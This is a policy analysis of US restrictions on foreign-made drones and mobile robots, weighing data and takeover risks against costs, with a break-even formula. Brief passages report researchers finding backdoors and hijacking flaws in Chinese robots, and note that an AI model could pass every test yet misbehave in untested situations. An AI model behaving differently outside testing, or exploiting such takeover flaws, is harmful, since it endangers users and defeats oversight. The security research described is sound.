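The listing came too late to be the main cause of some of these. Anduril was days away from starting production in March, less than three months after the listing, so it must have planned the plant earlier. Investors rarely negotiate a $600 million round in a month, though Zipline's investors may have anticipated the ban, since Congress had set the December deadline for DJI a year before. The larger defence budget better explains the growth of military makers, which have less reason to respond to the listing.

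Skydio's pledge is the largest item and the most plausible effect of the ban, because the company sells to police forces and utilities that could otherwise choose DJI. Spread over five years, the $3.5 billion would come to $700 million a year, nearly four times Skydio's estimated 2024 revenue. The company can't pay for that from present sales, so the pledge depends on fast growth or outside money. Axon's $1.2 billion investment, reported in November, would cover about a third of the pledge if Skydio spent all the money on the plan. The pledge is therefore partly a forecast that demand will keep rising, and the restrictions on DJI help make that forecast credible.

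Foreign companies' expansion in the United States may be better evidence of the listing's effects, because the listing gives them a direct reason to produce there. The FCC's examples include Orqa, a Croatian drone maker that launched an independent American company in May, and Tekever of Portugal, which opened its first American office. But a company can use an American office to sell drones made elsewhere, and both companies also have military customers to pursue.

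The FCC expects its military-grade plan to bring in more money in the same way, because buyers who lost their foreign supply would turn to American factories. That seems to depend on who the buyers are, since Interior's bureaus bought almost nothing for three years after losing theirs. Large utilities can probably pay twice as much for a thermal drone, but many volunteer rescue teams cannot.

The onshoring plans behind the conditional approvals could eventually provide a stricter test than any pledge. If officials published how many drones and components each company had made in the United States by each date in its plan, outsiders could measure the growth in output and see whether companies had moved battery and motor production or only final assembly.

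## Could narrower rules have reduced the risk for less?

Narrower rules could probably have removed most of the data risk for much less than the bans cost, at least for agencies that seldom film anything secret. They would have done less to prevent remote interference, and almost nothing to prepare agencies for a supplier that stops delivering. The table compares four alternatives to a blanket ban, which excludes a product because of who made it or where, whatever its use.

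| Rule | Data reaching a foreign state | Remote interference | Supply cut-off | Help for American makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits by mission | Much lower at sensitive sites, unchanged elsewhere | Lower at sensitive sites | Little change | Small market for sensitive work |
| Technical controls | Lower if staff apply them every time | Partly lower, since the maker's firmware stays | No change | None |
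| Bans on certain parts and software | Lower if buyers can trace origin | Lower, including through updates | No change for parts outside the rule | Some, for makers of the covered parts |
| Funded, gradual replacement | No change until old drones retire | No change until old drones retire | Lower only if the new drones use few Chinese parts | Steady orders |

### Limits on where foreign drones may fly

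The Pentagon let units apply for mission-based exemptions while it was suspending commercial drones. The Department of the Interior took its test for whether a setting was "benign" from the Air Force's instructions to applicants.

Interior's figures allow a rough estimate of what a mission rule would have cost. The 2% of its flights that took place outside benign settings came to about 670 in eleven years, or about 60 a year. Its drones averaged about 13 flights each in 2019, so five compliant drones could in principle have done all the sensitive work. At the average price Interior paid in 2023, five would have cost about $75,000. Interior would have needed more because its sites are scattered and crews need spares, but even fifty would have cost only about $750,000. Under the grounding, the department instead lost thousands of flights a year.

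Interior's order allowed or barred flights based on their urgency. Crews could fly a Chinese drone over any wildfire, whatever was nearby, but could not use the same drone to count turtles on a public beach. That made sense as a way to protect lives, but it stopped many of the flights from which a foreign government could have learned the least.

Some police forces have set their own rules on which drones to use for which missions. Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate* describes agencies that buy approved drones for infrastructure inspections and major events and keep their existing ones for routine calls. The article compares this with the State Department's decision in 2006 to keep computers made by Lenovo, a Chinese company, off classified and sensitive networks but use them elsewhere. One of the article's two authors directs an association of public safety drone programmes,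 so he has a stake in the drones' continued use.

The Lenovo comparison is imperfect because an office computer stays on one network, while a police drone may search for a lost child in the afternoon and film a raid that night. A department with two fleets also has to train pilots on both and rely on officers to pick the right one, even when they are tired. Interior could manage this because a central office approved its drones and, from 2020, made the bureaus report the setting of every flight, but a village police force has no such office. It also cannot rely on the maker's software to keep drones away from sensitive sites, since DJI removed its flight restrictions in a 2025 update.

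### Technical controls and the Government Edition

Technical controls are meant to stop a drone from leaking data or accepting outside commands, whoever built it. The simplest ones are cheap. Federal purchasing guidance summarised by Police1 recommends moving files through a computer with no internet connection and scanning them for malware. Agencies can also restrict which apps run on the controller, or replace DJI's flight app with another company's.

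These steps close the easiest routes for data to leak, but the drone's firmware still comes from DJI, and staff have to follow the steps on every flight. Settings can also mislead careful users. Police1 recommends DJI's Local Data Mode, but OnDefend later found that it does not take the whole controller offline. Compliance is also hard to check. The editor of DroneXL writes that he has spoken to programme managers who handle data offline and restrict their apps but have no cybersecurity documents to show an auditor.

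Interior went much further with the two Government Edition drones it approved in July 2019. According to DroneDJ (2019), DJI said the drones would pair only with other Government Edition hardware, a restriction meant to keep out insecure equipment and unauthorised apps. National Law Review reports that Interior also cut the drones off from the public internet.

The tests gave reasons for these extra layers. Winter, who read the technical report, noted that even the special edition contacted DJI's website. This contact alone reveals little about a flight, but it means the software could still connect to the company. Interior had also tried a secure system from the Pentagon, but found it could not do the mapping and image processing the bureaus needed.

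The department stopped non-emergency flights by these drones less than four months after approving them. No published test result explains the change, and Idaho National Laboratory's favourable review came in the same month.

The wording and purpose of the January 2020 order explain it better. The order judged drones by their makers' nationality and the origin of their parts, so secure software could not make a DJI drone acceptable. A software fix also could not serve the order's industrial aim. In an October 2020 memo published by DroneXL (2020), the Interior secretary relaxed the approval process by exempting only drones that the Pentagon had vetted. The Government Edition was not exempted, although Interior itself had vetted it.

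Interior had doubted that it could afford to test every update, and skipping updates would have left known flaws unrepaired. But several agencies could have shared the cost of testing, since NOAA had already authorised its scientists to buy the two models and the Forest Service wanted them too.

The savings from shared testing could be large. Police1 cites an estimate that American public safety agencies fly about 25,000 DJI drones. If a compliant drone costs $3,000 a year more to own, as in the earlier example of a $20,000 replacement for a $5,000 DJI model, replacing them all would cost an extra $75 million a year. The public could spend a good part of that on having a national laboratory test each new version and still save money. But DJI would have to cooperate, and no test can prove that firmware contains no hidden function, so shared testing looks like a good tradeoff for a fire department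 but a poor one for an air base.

### The connected-vehicle rule

A rule on parts and software restricts only the components that handle data or control the machine. Section 848 already does this for the Pentagon's drones. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, is the most developed example for a whole market. It concerns cars that communicate by mobile network, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite.

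The Bureau first considered restricting six systems, including operating systems, driver assistance and battery management. After industry objected that this was too broad, the Bureau kept only the connectivity system, which links the car to the outside world, and the automated driving system, which can drive without a person. These are the most direct routes for stealing data or sending a car commands. Because the Bureau left out battery management, the rule does little about dependence on Chinese batteries.

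The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* page gives the timetable for vehicles under 10,001 pounds. Cars already on the road are exempt.

| Starts | What the rule prohibits |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Companies tied to China or Russia may not sell connected vehicles |
| Model year 2027 | Nobody may import or sell connected vehicles with connectivity or automated-driving software from such companies |
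| Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year | Nobody may import connectivity hardware from such companies |

The first prohibition is itself a ban by origin. As proposed, it applied to a Chinese-controlled carmaker even if all its covered hardware and software came from elsewhere. The Bureau also decided that meeting international cybersecurity standards was not enough, because those standards do not address suppliers that a hostile government can command. It does consider such standards when a company asks for an exception, and may require yearly outside assessments as a condition of granting one.

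The Bureau's vehicle rule addresses the objection that an update can change a trusted device. Carmakers may keep software components that Chinese firms supplied before 17 March 2026, but only if no company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or alters them afterwards. The FCC's drone listing has no such safeguard, and DJI can still update the drones it has already sold. But the vehicle rule does not count firmware as covered software, so until the hardware ban starts, a new car may contain a Chinese communications module that runs Chinese firmware.

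Origin proved hard to document. The Bureau first wanted lists of hardware and software components and of every outside computer the hardware contacts. Companies replied that app providers control many of those connections, so no carmaker could list them all. The Bureau dropped both demands. Companies now declare that they have checked their supply chains, and they may rely on their suppliers' assessments to do so. They must keep records for ten years, and a violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $368,136.

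The Bureau expects about 430 declarations and requests a year and allows 20 hours of staff time for each, roughly the work of four full-time employees. That is enough to read the paperwork but probably not to inspect much code. A similar system for drones would struggle with sellers who hide their suppliers. The FCC suspects that several companies selling copies of DJI equipment do this.

### What the vehicle rule costs, and its unmeasured benefits

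GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) reports the official cost estimate of $160 million to $250 million a year, in 2023 dollars. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the cost is roughly $10 to $16 per vehicle. Paperwork accounts for little of it. The Bureau expected 27 to 215 firms to spend $24,200 to $48,400 each per year on compliance, a total of at most about $10 million. The rest presumably comes from changing suppliers and from higher prices.

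These estimates are uncertain. The Bureau doubled its estimate of the hours lawyers would need for initial compliance after companies said it had underestimated how complex their supply chains are. The Commerce Department predicted that the earlier, broader proposal would reduce annual sales by 1,680 to 25,841 vehicles, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Even the high figure is under 0.2% of the market.

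In its official analysis, the Bureau describes two benefits of the rule, better protection from foreign adversaries and a smaller chance of a catastrophic attack through stolen data or remote control. It does not quantify either, so the analysis cannot show whether the rule is worth the cost, though it does give the public a cost figure to weigh against the danger.

The low cost per car would not carry over to drones. Chinese brands had almost no share of the American car market when the rule appeared, so it mostly guarded against future dependence. DJI already had most of the drone market, and a rule on radios and software would still have excluded nearly all of its drones unless owners could replace those parts. The $8,000 radio modification that Interior officials described to GAO would add about 15% to the price of a $52,000 fire-lighting drone, but few owners would pay that much to keep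 a basic camera drone.

The first evidence on compliance comes from companies asking for exceptions. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported in June that Ford wanted permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China. Carmakers were therefore taking the rule seriously, but some still depended on the models it restricts. Bea's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026) reports that by December the rule was also keeping several foreign-made electric cars off the American market.

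Congress is already considering broader rules than the Bureau's. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) described bills in July 2026 with ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China. *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) reported a bipartisan agreement on 4 December on legislation whose bans would begin in January 2027. A company that removes Chinese software to comply with today's rule could still lose its market because of a shareholder. Drone buyers had a similar experience when rules on government purchases grew into limits on the whole market. The prospect of broader rules weakens the incentive to invest in meeting a narrow one.

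### Gradual replacement with funding

A funded phase-out eventually removes the same drones as a ban, but without scrapping working aircraft. Arkansas gave its police until 2027, while Florida grounded drones first and offered grants later. If the 25,000 DJI drones in public safety fleets are on average halfway through a five-year life, and a replacement costs $20,000, grounding them all at once would waste about $10,000 per drone, or $250 million in total. A five-year phase-out would avoid nearly all of that waste, but not the extra $75 million a year for compliant drones, and foreign drones would go on filming in the meantime.

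A grace period achieves much less without money for replacements. After Interior lifted its grounding in 2022, its bureaus had time to replace their old drones but too little money, and the fleet aged faster than they could renew it. A workable phase-out needs a budget and a supplier that can deliver before the deadline.

Supporters of a blanket ban object that narrower rules don't build an industry, and they are right about the first two options. A mission rule would have given American makers a few dozen sales to Interior, and technical controls would have given them none. But the actual ban brought them only 23 sales to the department's four main drone bureaus in three years. Of the four options, only funding creates orders that manufacturers can plan around. The government could also pay for missing parts directly, as the Pentagon's innovation office did with flight computers and radios,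 without forbidding anyone to buy foreign drones.

### Japan and Australia

Japan's rule for government drones depends on the work they do and names no country. Under a policy adopted in September 2020, ministries must have the security risk checked before they buy drones for sensitive work, such as policing and inspecting critical infrastructure. A drone's origin can count against it in that check. Drones for routine work do not face the same scrutiny.

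Australia's Defence Department relied on controls at first. It suspended its DJI drones for about two weeks in August 2017, then resumed flights under revised procedures. In 2023 it suspended them again during a security review. The controls had allowed nearly six years of flying, but they did not settle whether the drones were safe enough for a military.

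## Do the drone lessons carry over to humanoid and other mobile robots?

Some of the lessons carry over. Chinese firms lead the market for both humanoids and drones, and American makers of both need Chinese parts, so a ban on foreign robots could run into the same shortages. But few Americans owned a humanoid or four-legged robot when the FCC restricted foreign ones in July 2026, so the rule has disrupted much less than the drone bans did, at least for now. The security case is also stronger for humanoids than for drones, because robots work inside homes and factories, where they can record more private things than a drone can over a national park.

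In the week before the FCC acted, a bipartisan group in Congress was pushing a bill to keep Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure. The group warned that Beijing was repeating the strategy that had won it the drone market, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).

### What counts as a foreign robot

The FCC took its definition of an "advanced robotic device" from the executive branch's national security determination. A machine must meet all of these conditions, which the law firm K&L Gates sets out in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026):

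- it can move over the ground, navigate or avoid obstacles;
- it works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or its own sensors;
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), counting any docking station;
- it has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation.

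The software counts whether it runs on the robot or on a remote computer. It includes an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

The definition excludes drones, underwater vehicles, rail vehicles and connected road vehicles of any weight. It also excludes medical devices and fixed robots, such as the arms on a car production line. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the medical exclusion covers surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs.

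Household machines are covered if they meet the conditions, and many robot vacuums and lawn mowers do. The law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* concludes that officials included them on purpose, because part of the officials' evidence was a flaw in household robots. This is more convincing than the suggestion in Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* that officials may have included vacuums by accident, since the FCC also confirmed in its published answers that vacuums and mowers are covered.

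"Foreign-produced" has a precise meaning that it lacked in the drone entry. A robot is foreign unless it passes the test for a domestic product under the Buy American Act, a law on federal purchasing. To pass, it must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. A robot with $40,000 of parts can therefore pass only if less than $14,000 of them are foreign through 2028, and less than $10,000 from 2029. Japanese and German parts count against the limit as much as Chinese ones. An American company that assembles humanoids in Texas from mostly imported parts makes foreign robots under this rule.

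The test doesn't depend on where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software. A robot designed in China could count as American if a factory in Ohio built it from mostly American parts, and so could an American robot that runs a Chinese AI model, but a Swedish mower with Swedish software needs an exemption.

| | Drones, December 2025 | Mobile robots, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of foreign origin | Made in a foreign country, without further definition | Fails the Buy American test |
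| Mostly American products | Exempt until 1 January 2028 | Outside the rule, with no end date |
| Components | Eight listed categories | None listed, but foreign parts count in the cost test |
| Who may grant exemptions | Pentagon or Homeland Security | Pentagon only |
| Pre-vetted list of exempt products | Blue UAS | None |
| Software updates for approved models | Until at least 1 January 2029 | Until at least 1 January 2029 |

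The entry lists no components, so anyone may still import a motor, battery or mechanical hand sold on its own, and owners can repair the robots they have. This is a sensible improvement on the drone entry.

Companies that want an exemption must apply by 1 January 2028. They must tell the Pentagon where they designed the robot and its software. They must also state how many workers they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much money they will invest in the United States, and then report every quarter. Sidley notes that the Pentagon can end an approval and permanently bar the company from applying again. Beijing accused the United States of protectionism when the entry appeared, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). These conditions give the charge some support, since a company whose robot poses no security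 risk still needs a plan to build it in America.

Makers needed permission to update software because a rule that took effect in December 2025 barred them from modifying listed equipment, even models the FCC had approved before listing them. Without a waiver, the rule would have blocked security patches for every approved foreign robot. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted it for software and firmware on the day of the listing. The FCC had given drones the same waiver until January 2027, and in May it extended that waiver to 2029. Makers still need separate permission to change a robot's hardware.

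### What researchers had found in robots

Officials justified the listing by citing the cybersecurity risk and the danger of depending on foreign suppliers. They wrote in the determination, quoted by the FCC (2026), that others could use the robots' data to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". They also pointed to the growing use of robots in defence and in monitoring critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

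The published evidence against foreign robots is more concrete than the evidence against foreign drones. K&L Gates describes three incidents that officials cited. In April 2025 researchers reported a possible backdoor in Chinese-made four-legged robots that would give an outsider the camera feed and full control. In September 2025 others published a way to take over robots made by Unitree, a Hangzhou company that sells low-cost humanoids and four-legged robots. A hijacked robot could then scan for others nearby, so an attack might spread through a fleet without further action by the attacker. In early 2026 a flaw exposed cameras, microphones and floor plans from thousands of household robots. The date and the reported figure of 7,000 robots match the DJI vacuum flaw that a customer found by accident.

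Within days of the September findings, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would soon send out the updates. That month the Spanish security firm Alias Robotics also reported that a Unitree G1 humanoid regularly sent operating data to servers in China without notifying its owner. If that finding holds for other units, it is the kind of evidence that six reviews of DJI's drones did not find.

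These findings show that outsiders could have taken over the robots or watched through them, but not that the Chinese government did. K&L Gates' summary mentions no injury and no involvement by a foreign state, and a careless company in any country could have made the same mistakes. The FCC entry does not require American robots to pass a security test, so a badly protected humanoid from California could go on sale while a well-protected one from Seoul could not. Interior made the same objection to drone bans. The usual reply, that Beijing can give a Chinese maker orders, is somewhat stronger here because researchers have found exploitable flaws.

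### Bills on government purchases

Congress restricted the government's own drone purchases years before the FCC restricted the market, but with robots the FCC acted first. The FCC's robot listing does not affect sales to federal agencies "at all", according to the FCC (2026) fact sheet, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop those purchases.

The House passed its version of the yearly defence bill on 22 July 2026. Section 163, the GUARD Act, would forbid the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China. Cleary Trade Watch (2026), a law firm's blog, predicts a limited effect because the Pentagon already faces other limits on what it can buy. The section does not cover four-legged robots or purchases by other agencies. It exempts assistive medical devices and industrial robots installed permanently in controlled factories.

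The defence bill had not become law by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's text with the one that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

The critical-infrastructure bill is closer to a limit by mission, since it would restrict robots according to where they work. It would do little to help American factories, but it would cover the places where a hijacked robot could do the most harm. The FCC entry applies equally to a robot at a power station and one in a flat.

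### Point by point

| Point of comparison | Mobile robots, compared with drones | Cost of a ban | Risk without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base | Far fewer humanoids, but many vacuums | Lower | Lower for now |
| Chinese share | About as high, in a much younger market | Similar now, may fall sooner | Similar |
| American makers and their parts | More capital, and more motors in each machine | Higher | Similar, because parts can still run short |
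| What the machine sees and does | Works indoors and can handle objects | Little difference | Higher |
| Updates and AI models | Often needs a connection to work | Little difference | Higher |
| Safety-critical public use | Little so far | Lower | Lower |

#### Installed base and Chinese share

Market researchers estimate that about 15,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025 and that Chinese companies made about 85% of them. If a tenth of the Chinese machines had gone to the United States, that would have been about 1,300, or a twentieth of the roughly 25,000 DJI drones that American public safety agencies alone are thought to fly. Those agencies had also built training, procedures and emergency plans around their drones, while hardly anyone had done so around humanoids.

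The rule therefore works as a precaution, like the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars. The Florida police lost working aircraft. A company that would have bought a better Chinese humanoid in 2028 will also lose out, though the loss won't appear on any invoice. Such losses are easy to overlook, and they could become large if humanoids turn out to be as useful as their makers expect.

Household robots are different because many Americans already own one. As with drones, the loss to buyers is the difference between last year's approved model and this year's, which is probably small at first.

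Chinese makers' 85% share of humanoids resembles DJI's estimated 70% to 90% of American civilian drone sales, but it rests on far fewer machines. This strengthens the argument that a protected industry can learn to compete. If costs follow Wright's learning rule from aircraft factories, experience gained in 2025 alone would leave non-Chinese makers with costs about 75% higher than their Chinese competitors. They would need to build about 10,500 more humanoids to match the Chinese total for that year. An American maker of camera drones would have had to build more than a million aircraft to offset the price gap that the Interior Department faced.

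This estimate is too favorable to the non-Chinese makers, since it treats each side as one company and assumes the Chinese makers stop selling, when they will continue to sell at home and in other countries, which the American rule does not cover. The protection is also weak at first, because private customers in America may still buy approved Chinese models. But if a ban on foreign products can ever help a young industry catch up, humanoids are a better candidate than camera drones were.

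#### American makers and Chinese parts

American humanoid makers such as Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics started with far more money than Skydio had. Figure alone announced more than $1 billion of new funding in September 2025, ten months before the FCC acted. Closing the market to Chinese rivals may still help these companies, but they needed protection less than drone makers did.

The supply of parts for humanoids is more vulnerable to disruption than the supply for drones. A small drone typically flies on four motors, while a humanoid has dozens of joints, most with their own motor. Most of these motors are the same kind that drones use, with strong rare-earth magnets that come largely from China. Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that China's limits on magnet exports were affecting production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid.

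Foreign parts create a legal problem as well as a practical one. Davis (2026) writes in *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company* that virtually no robots met the listing's requirements when it appeared. If that is right, most American makers will also have to change suppliers or ask the Pentagon for an exemption before they can sell a new model. The rule is meant to favour these makers but, as with drones, it could delay them.

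Passing the test would not protect a maker from a supply cut-off either, because the test adds up the cost of parts regardless of whether the robot could work without them. Magnets may account for a small share of a robot's cost, so a company could buy all of them from China, pass easily and still have to stop production if Beijing blocked the shipments, as it blocked Skydio's batteries in 2024.

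#### What robots see and can do

The Interior Department's own test classed about 98% of its drone flights as taking place in benign settings. Hardly any robot vacuum trips through private homes would pass that test. A warehouse robot maps the building and films the people who work there, and a humanoid in a factory may film unreleased products. The argument that a foreign power gains little by stealing pictures of public land therefore doesn't apply to most robots.

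The risk of spying by foreign governments is concentrated in the homes of officials and engineers and in sensitive workplaces. Everyone else faces the ordinary harm of strangers watching them through a robot. Better security rules for all robots, including American ones, would reduce that harm more directly than a ban based on country of origin.

Someone who takes over a drone can crash it or point its camera, but someone who takes over a humanoid might also use it to open a valve or hurt a person standing next to it. Today's robots are slow and run for only a few hours on a charge, and most work under supervision. The danger will grow as robots get stronger and people leave them alone more often. The best argument for acting early is that a rule takes years to change which robots are in use, so it has to anticipate that danger.

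#### Updates and AI models

Interior could keep its drones offline because a drone can fly and take photographs without the internet. Some robots can also work offline, and a factory can put its machines on a closed network. But a robot that sends what it sees to an AI model on a remote computer and waits for instructions stops being useful when its owner cuts the connection. Keeping the machines offline, the cheapest alternative to a drone ban, is therefore less effective for the most capable robots.

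AI models are also hard to inspect. Testers can read a drone's flight software line by line if the maker hands over the code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read that way. A model could pass every test and still behave badly in a rare situation the testers did not try. An update can also replace the model overnight.

These are good reasons to restrict who supplies and maintains a robot's software, but the FCC's entry doesn't do so. Sidley points out that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from, even though the definition includes AI weights. Approved Chinese robots will keep receiving updates from their makers until at least 2029, and the permission covers everything needed to keep a device working. Cutting off updates would have been worse, because owners of Unitree robots would have been left with known flaws. The connected-car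 rule offers a way to avoid both problems, because it limits which companies may maintain the software after a certain date.

#### Emergency and safety uses

Fire and rescue crews already relied on drones when the bans began. Ground robots do a few comparable jobs, mainly approaching bombs and armed suspects, and humanoids do almost none. The listing lets existing robots stay in use and excludes medical devices, where a shortage would be most dangerous.

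The comparison could change within a few years. If care homes or fire services come to depend on mobile robots, having fewer models to choose from would begin to affect people's safety, as it did with drones. Nobody yet knows how many injuries a humanoid would prevent in a warehouse, so the harm from delaying its use is unknown.

### Research laboratories

A ban on Chinese robots may raise costs more for university laboratories than the drone bans did for drone users. Many laboratories buy Chinese robots because they are cheap. Unitree launched its four-legged Go2 in 2023 at a starting price of $1,600, although the versions that researchers can program cost several times more. Boston Dynamics, an American company with a South Korean owner, put its four-legged Spot on sale in 2020 for $74,500. Part of the price gap reflects differences in strength and reliability, but a laboratory that needs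 several robots for students to break and repair may not need the extra quality or be able to afford it.

Under the July listing, laboratories can keep using their robots and buy more units of approved models, but they lose easy access to new models. This matters more in research than in policing because the newest hardware often determines which experiments are possible. American researchers could fall behind colleagues abroad who can buy any model, and their students would learn on older machines.

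An exception in the import rules lets companies and universities bring in up to 4,000 unapproved devices of each model for testing or product development. The FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40 for equipment on the Covered List, unless its chief engineer approves more. The proposal appeared on 7 August and comments closed on 8 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

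A cap of forty robots would be plenty for most university groups but too low for a company that wants to run hundreds of cheap humanoids to collect training data for an AI model. Developers working only on products for the federal government would get a separate exception with no cap, so a defence contractor could import more Chinese robots than a start-up building machines for hospitals.

It is less clear whether ordinary academic work counts as "testing and evaluation", since a study of how robots walk may not evaluate a product. Another exception allows imports of up to three devices for personal use. The FCC has proposed defining personal use to include non-commercial use by a not-for-profit body, which might cover a university. But it also asked whether to abolish this exception for listed equipment. A university planning a three-year project therefore cannot know whether the exception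 will cover the next robot it needs.

Stricter limits could also make security flaws harder to find. Researchers had to examine Unitree's robots to discover the flaws in them. If independent testers can't get new foreign models, Americans will learn less about machines that their allies use and that may still reach the country through an exemption.

A funding ban on foreign robots, like the one on drones in the American Security Drone Act, would hurt laboratories much more than the FCC has, because they could no longer use grants to buy even the approved models. No such law covers robots yet.

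### The first four months

In September 2026, the Pentagon granted its first exemption for robots to Husqvarna, a Swedish lawn mower company. The exemption lets Husqvarna sell products based on four new platforms, which it expects to launch in the United States in 2027. The approval has no end date, while approvals for Asus internet routers in the same notice expire in March 2028. Husqvarna said the decision reflected its standards for security and customer data. Its chief executive acknowledged that few American households have bought its mowers. The exemption may help it attract more buyers, since rivals without one cannot launch new models.

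The second relief was for factories. In October the FCC for the first time let a company change the hardware of a robot the agency had already approved, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). This was presumably the waiver that Intel received that month for foreign-made factory robots, described in TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Intel makes computer chips, and Washington is trying to bring chip production back to the United States. The listing, meant to encourage domestic robot production, had hindered that effort, and the FCC had to grant relief case by case.

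So far, buyers have mainly lost choice. Davis complained that new mowers with edge-trimming arms, shown at a Berlin trade fair, could not be sold in America without an exemption. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reports that makers in China were still working out how much of their future range the rule would block.

Robot prices should be slow to react because approved models remain on sale, but importers could decide against stocking a product that the FCC could ban from sale with one vote. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after DJI's listing, although dealers could legally import every approved model. The listing may explain only part of the fall, because customs officers had been blocking DJI's shipments since 2024.

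Four months is also too short a time to credit the rule with new factories. Investors were already putting billions of dollars into American humanoid companies before July, so later funding rounds alone wouldn't show that the rule had an effect. The quarterly reports that exempted companies must file would be better evidence if the Pentagon published them.

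## How can one tell whether a ban on foreign robots is worth its cost?

Because nobody can count the attacks that a ban on foreign robots prevents, break-even analysis is a suitable way to judge whether the ban is worth its cost. The analyst adds up the measurable costs, which are most of the total, calculates how large the unmeasured benefit must be to match them, and judges whether a benefit of that size is believable.

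### What federal guidance recommends

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) describes the method in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of major regulations. An agency should first put a dollar value on everything it can. If it cannot value benefits that are likely to be important, it should work out how small they could be before the rule stops being worthwhile. It should also compare the rule with its best guess of what would happen otherwise, and with stricter and milder alternatives.

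The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from 2003. In the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump told OMB to revoke the November 2023 version and bring back the older one. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. For break-even analysis, the versions differ mainly in the discount rate, which makes a cost or benefit count for less the later it arrives. The 2003 version uses 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%.

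As an independent regulator, the FCC was long exempt from this system. President Trump extended White House review of regulations to such agencies in February 2025, and the White House issued interim guidance that April. But the robot entry carried out an executive-branch finding of "unacceptable" risk, and the FCC has to act on such a finding regardless of cost (FCC 2026).

The method takes little extra work, as the connected-car rule shows. GAO reports that the rule costs $160 million to $250 million a year. If the catastrophic attack that the Commerce Department fears would cost $10 billion, the rule is worth its cost as long as it prevents one such attack every 40 to 60 years. Readers can dispute that figure more easily than the department's phrase "increased protection".

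### The formula

A ban on robots breaks even when

*p* × *L* + *B* = *R* + *S* + *H*

Every term except *L* is a yearly figure:

- *p* is the fall in the probability of a serious incident, such as a hijacked fleet or a large theft of data;
- *L* is the cost of one such incident;
- *B* is any benefit to domestic industry;
- *R* is the extra cost of replacing the robots;
- *S* is the value of the work that nobody does, or does less well, while robots are missing;
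- *H* is the cost of the added danger to people who do the robots' work.

The analyst usually knows least about *p* and *L*, but can assume a value for one and calculate the minimum the other must reach. For a given *p*, the ban is worth its cost if an incident would cost at least (*R* + *S* + *H* − *B*) / *p*.

### A city with 50 foreign robots

Suppose a city uses 50 foreign four-legged robots to inspect sewers and tunnels, and a new state law grounds them all at once. Apart from the price ratio and the value placed on a life, the inputs are invented:

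- A foreign robot costs $20,000 and lasts five years. The city's robots are, on average, halfway through their lives.
- A compliant robot costs 1.65 times as much, or $33,000. GAO found that ratio for the Interior Department's fire-lighting drones, its closest comparison of like with like.
- Each robot saves the city $10,000 a year compared with sending crews. Late deliveries and retraining halve the fleet's work for two years.
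- In those two years, staff enter dangerous places more often, which adds a 1 in 500 chance each year that one of them dies. Federal agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $13 million, so this costs about $25,000 a year.
- The ban cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. It doesn't fall to zero, because attackers can break into American robots too.
- The industrial benefit is zero.

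The new fleet costs $1.65 million. Without the ban, the city would have kept using its old robots for another two and a half years, then used up about $500,000 worth of new foreign ones by the end of the fifth year. The ban therefore raises replacement costs by $1.15 million over five years. Lost service adds $500,000 and the added danger $50,000, for a total of $1.7 million, or $340,000 a year.

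Dividing $340,000 by 0.01 gives $34 million, so the ban is worth its cost if a serious incident would cost the city at least that much. Discounting raises the threshold to about $37 million at 3% and $40 million at 7%, because the city pays most of the costs early.

Baltimore's budget office put the cost of the 2019 ransomware attack on the city's computers at about $18 million. If a robot incident cost the same, the ban would be worth its cost only if it lowered the yearly risk by at least 1.9 percentage points, nearly all of the 2% risk assumed here. On these numbers, the city should ground its robots only if it thinks a hijacked fleet could do about twice as much damage as that attack did. Damage on that scale is conceivable if the robots can open valves in a waterworks, but hard to believe if they only film sewers.

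### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | First value | New value | Incident cost at which the ban pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $34 million |
| Price ratio | 1.65 | 5.8, the rise in Interior's average price | $117 million |
| Reduced service | 2 years | 4 years | $45 million |
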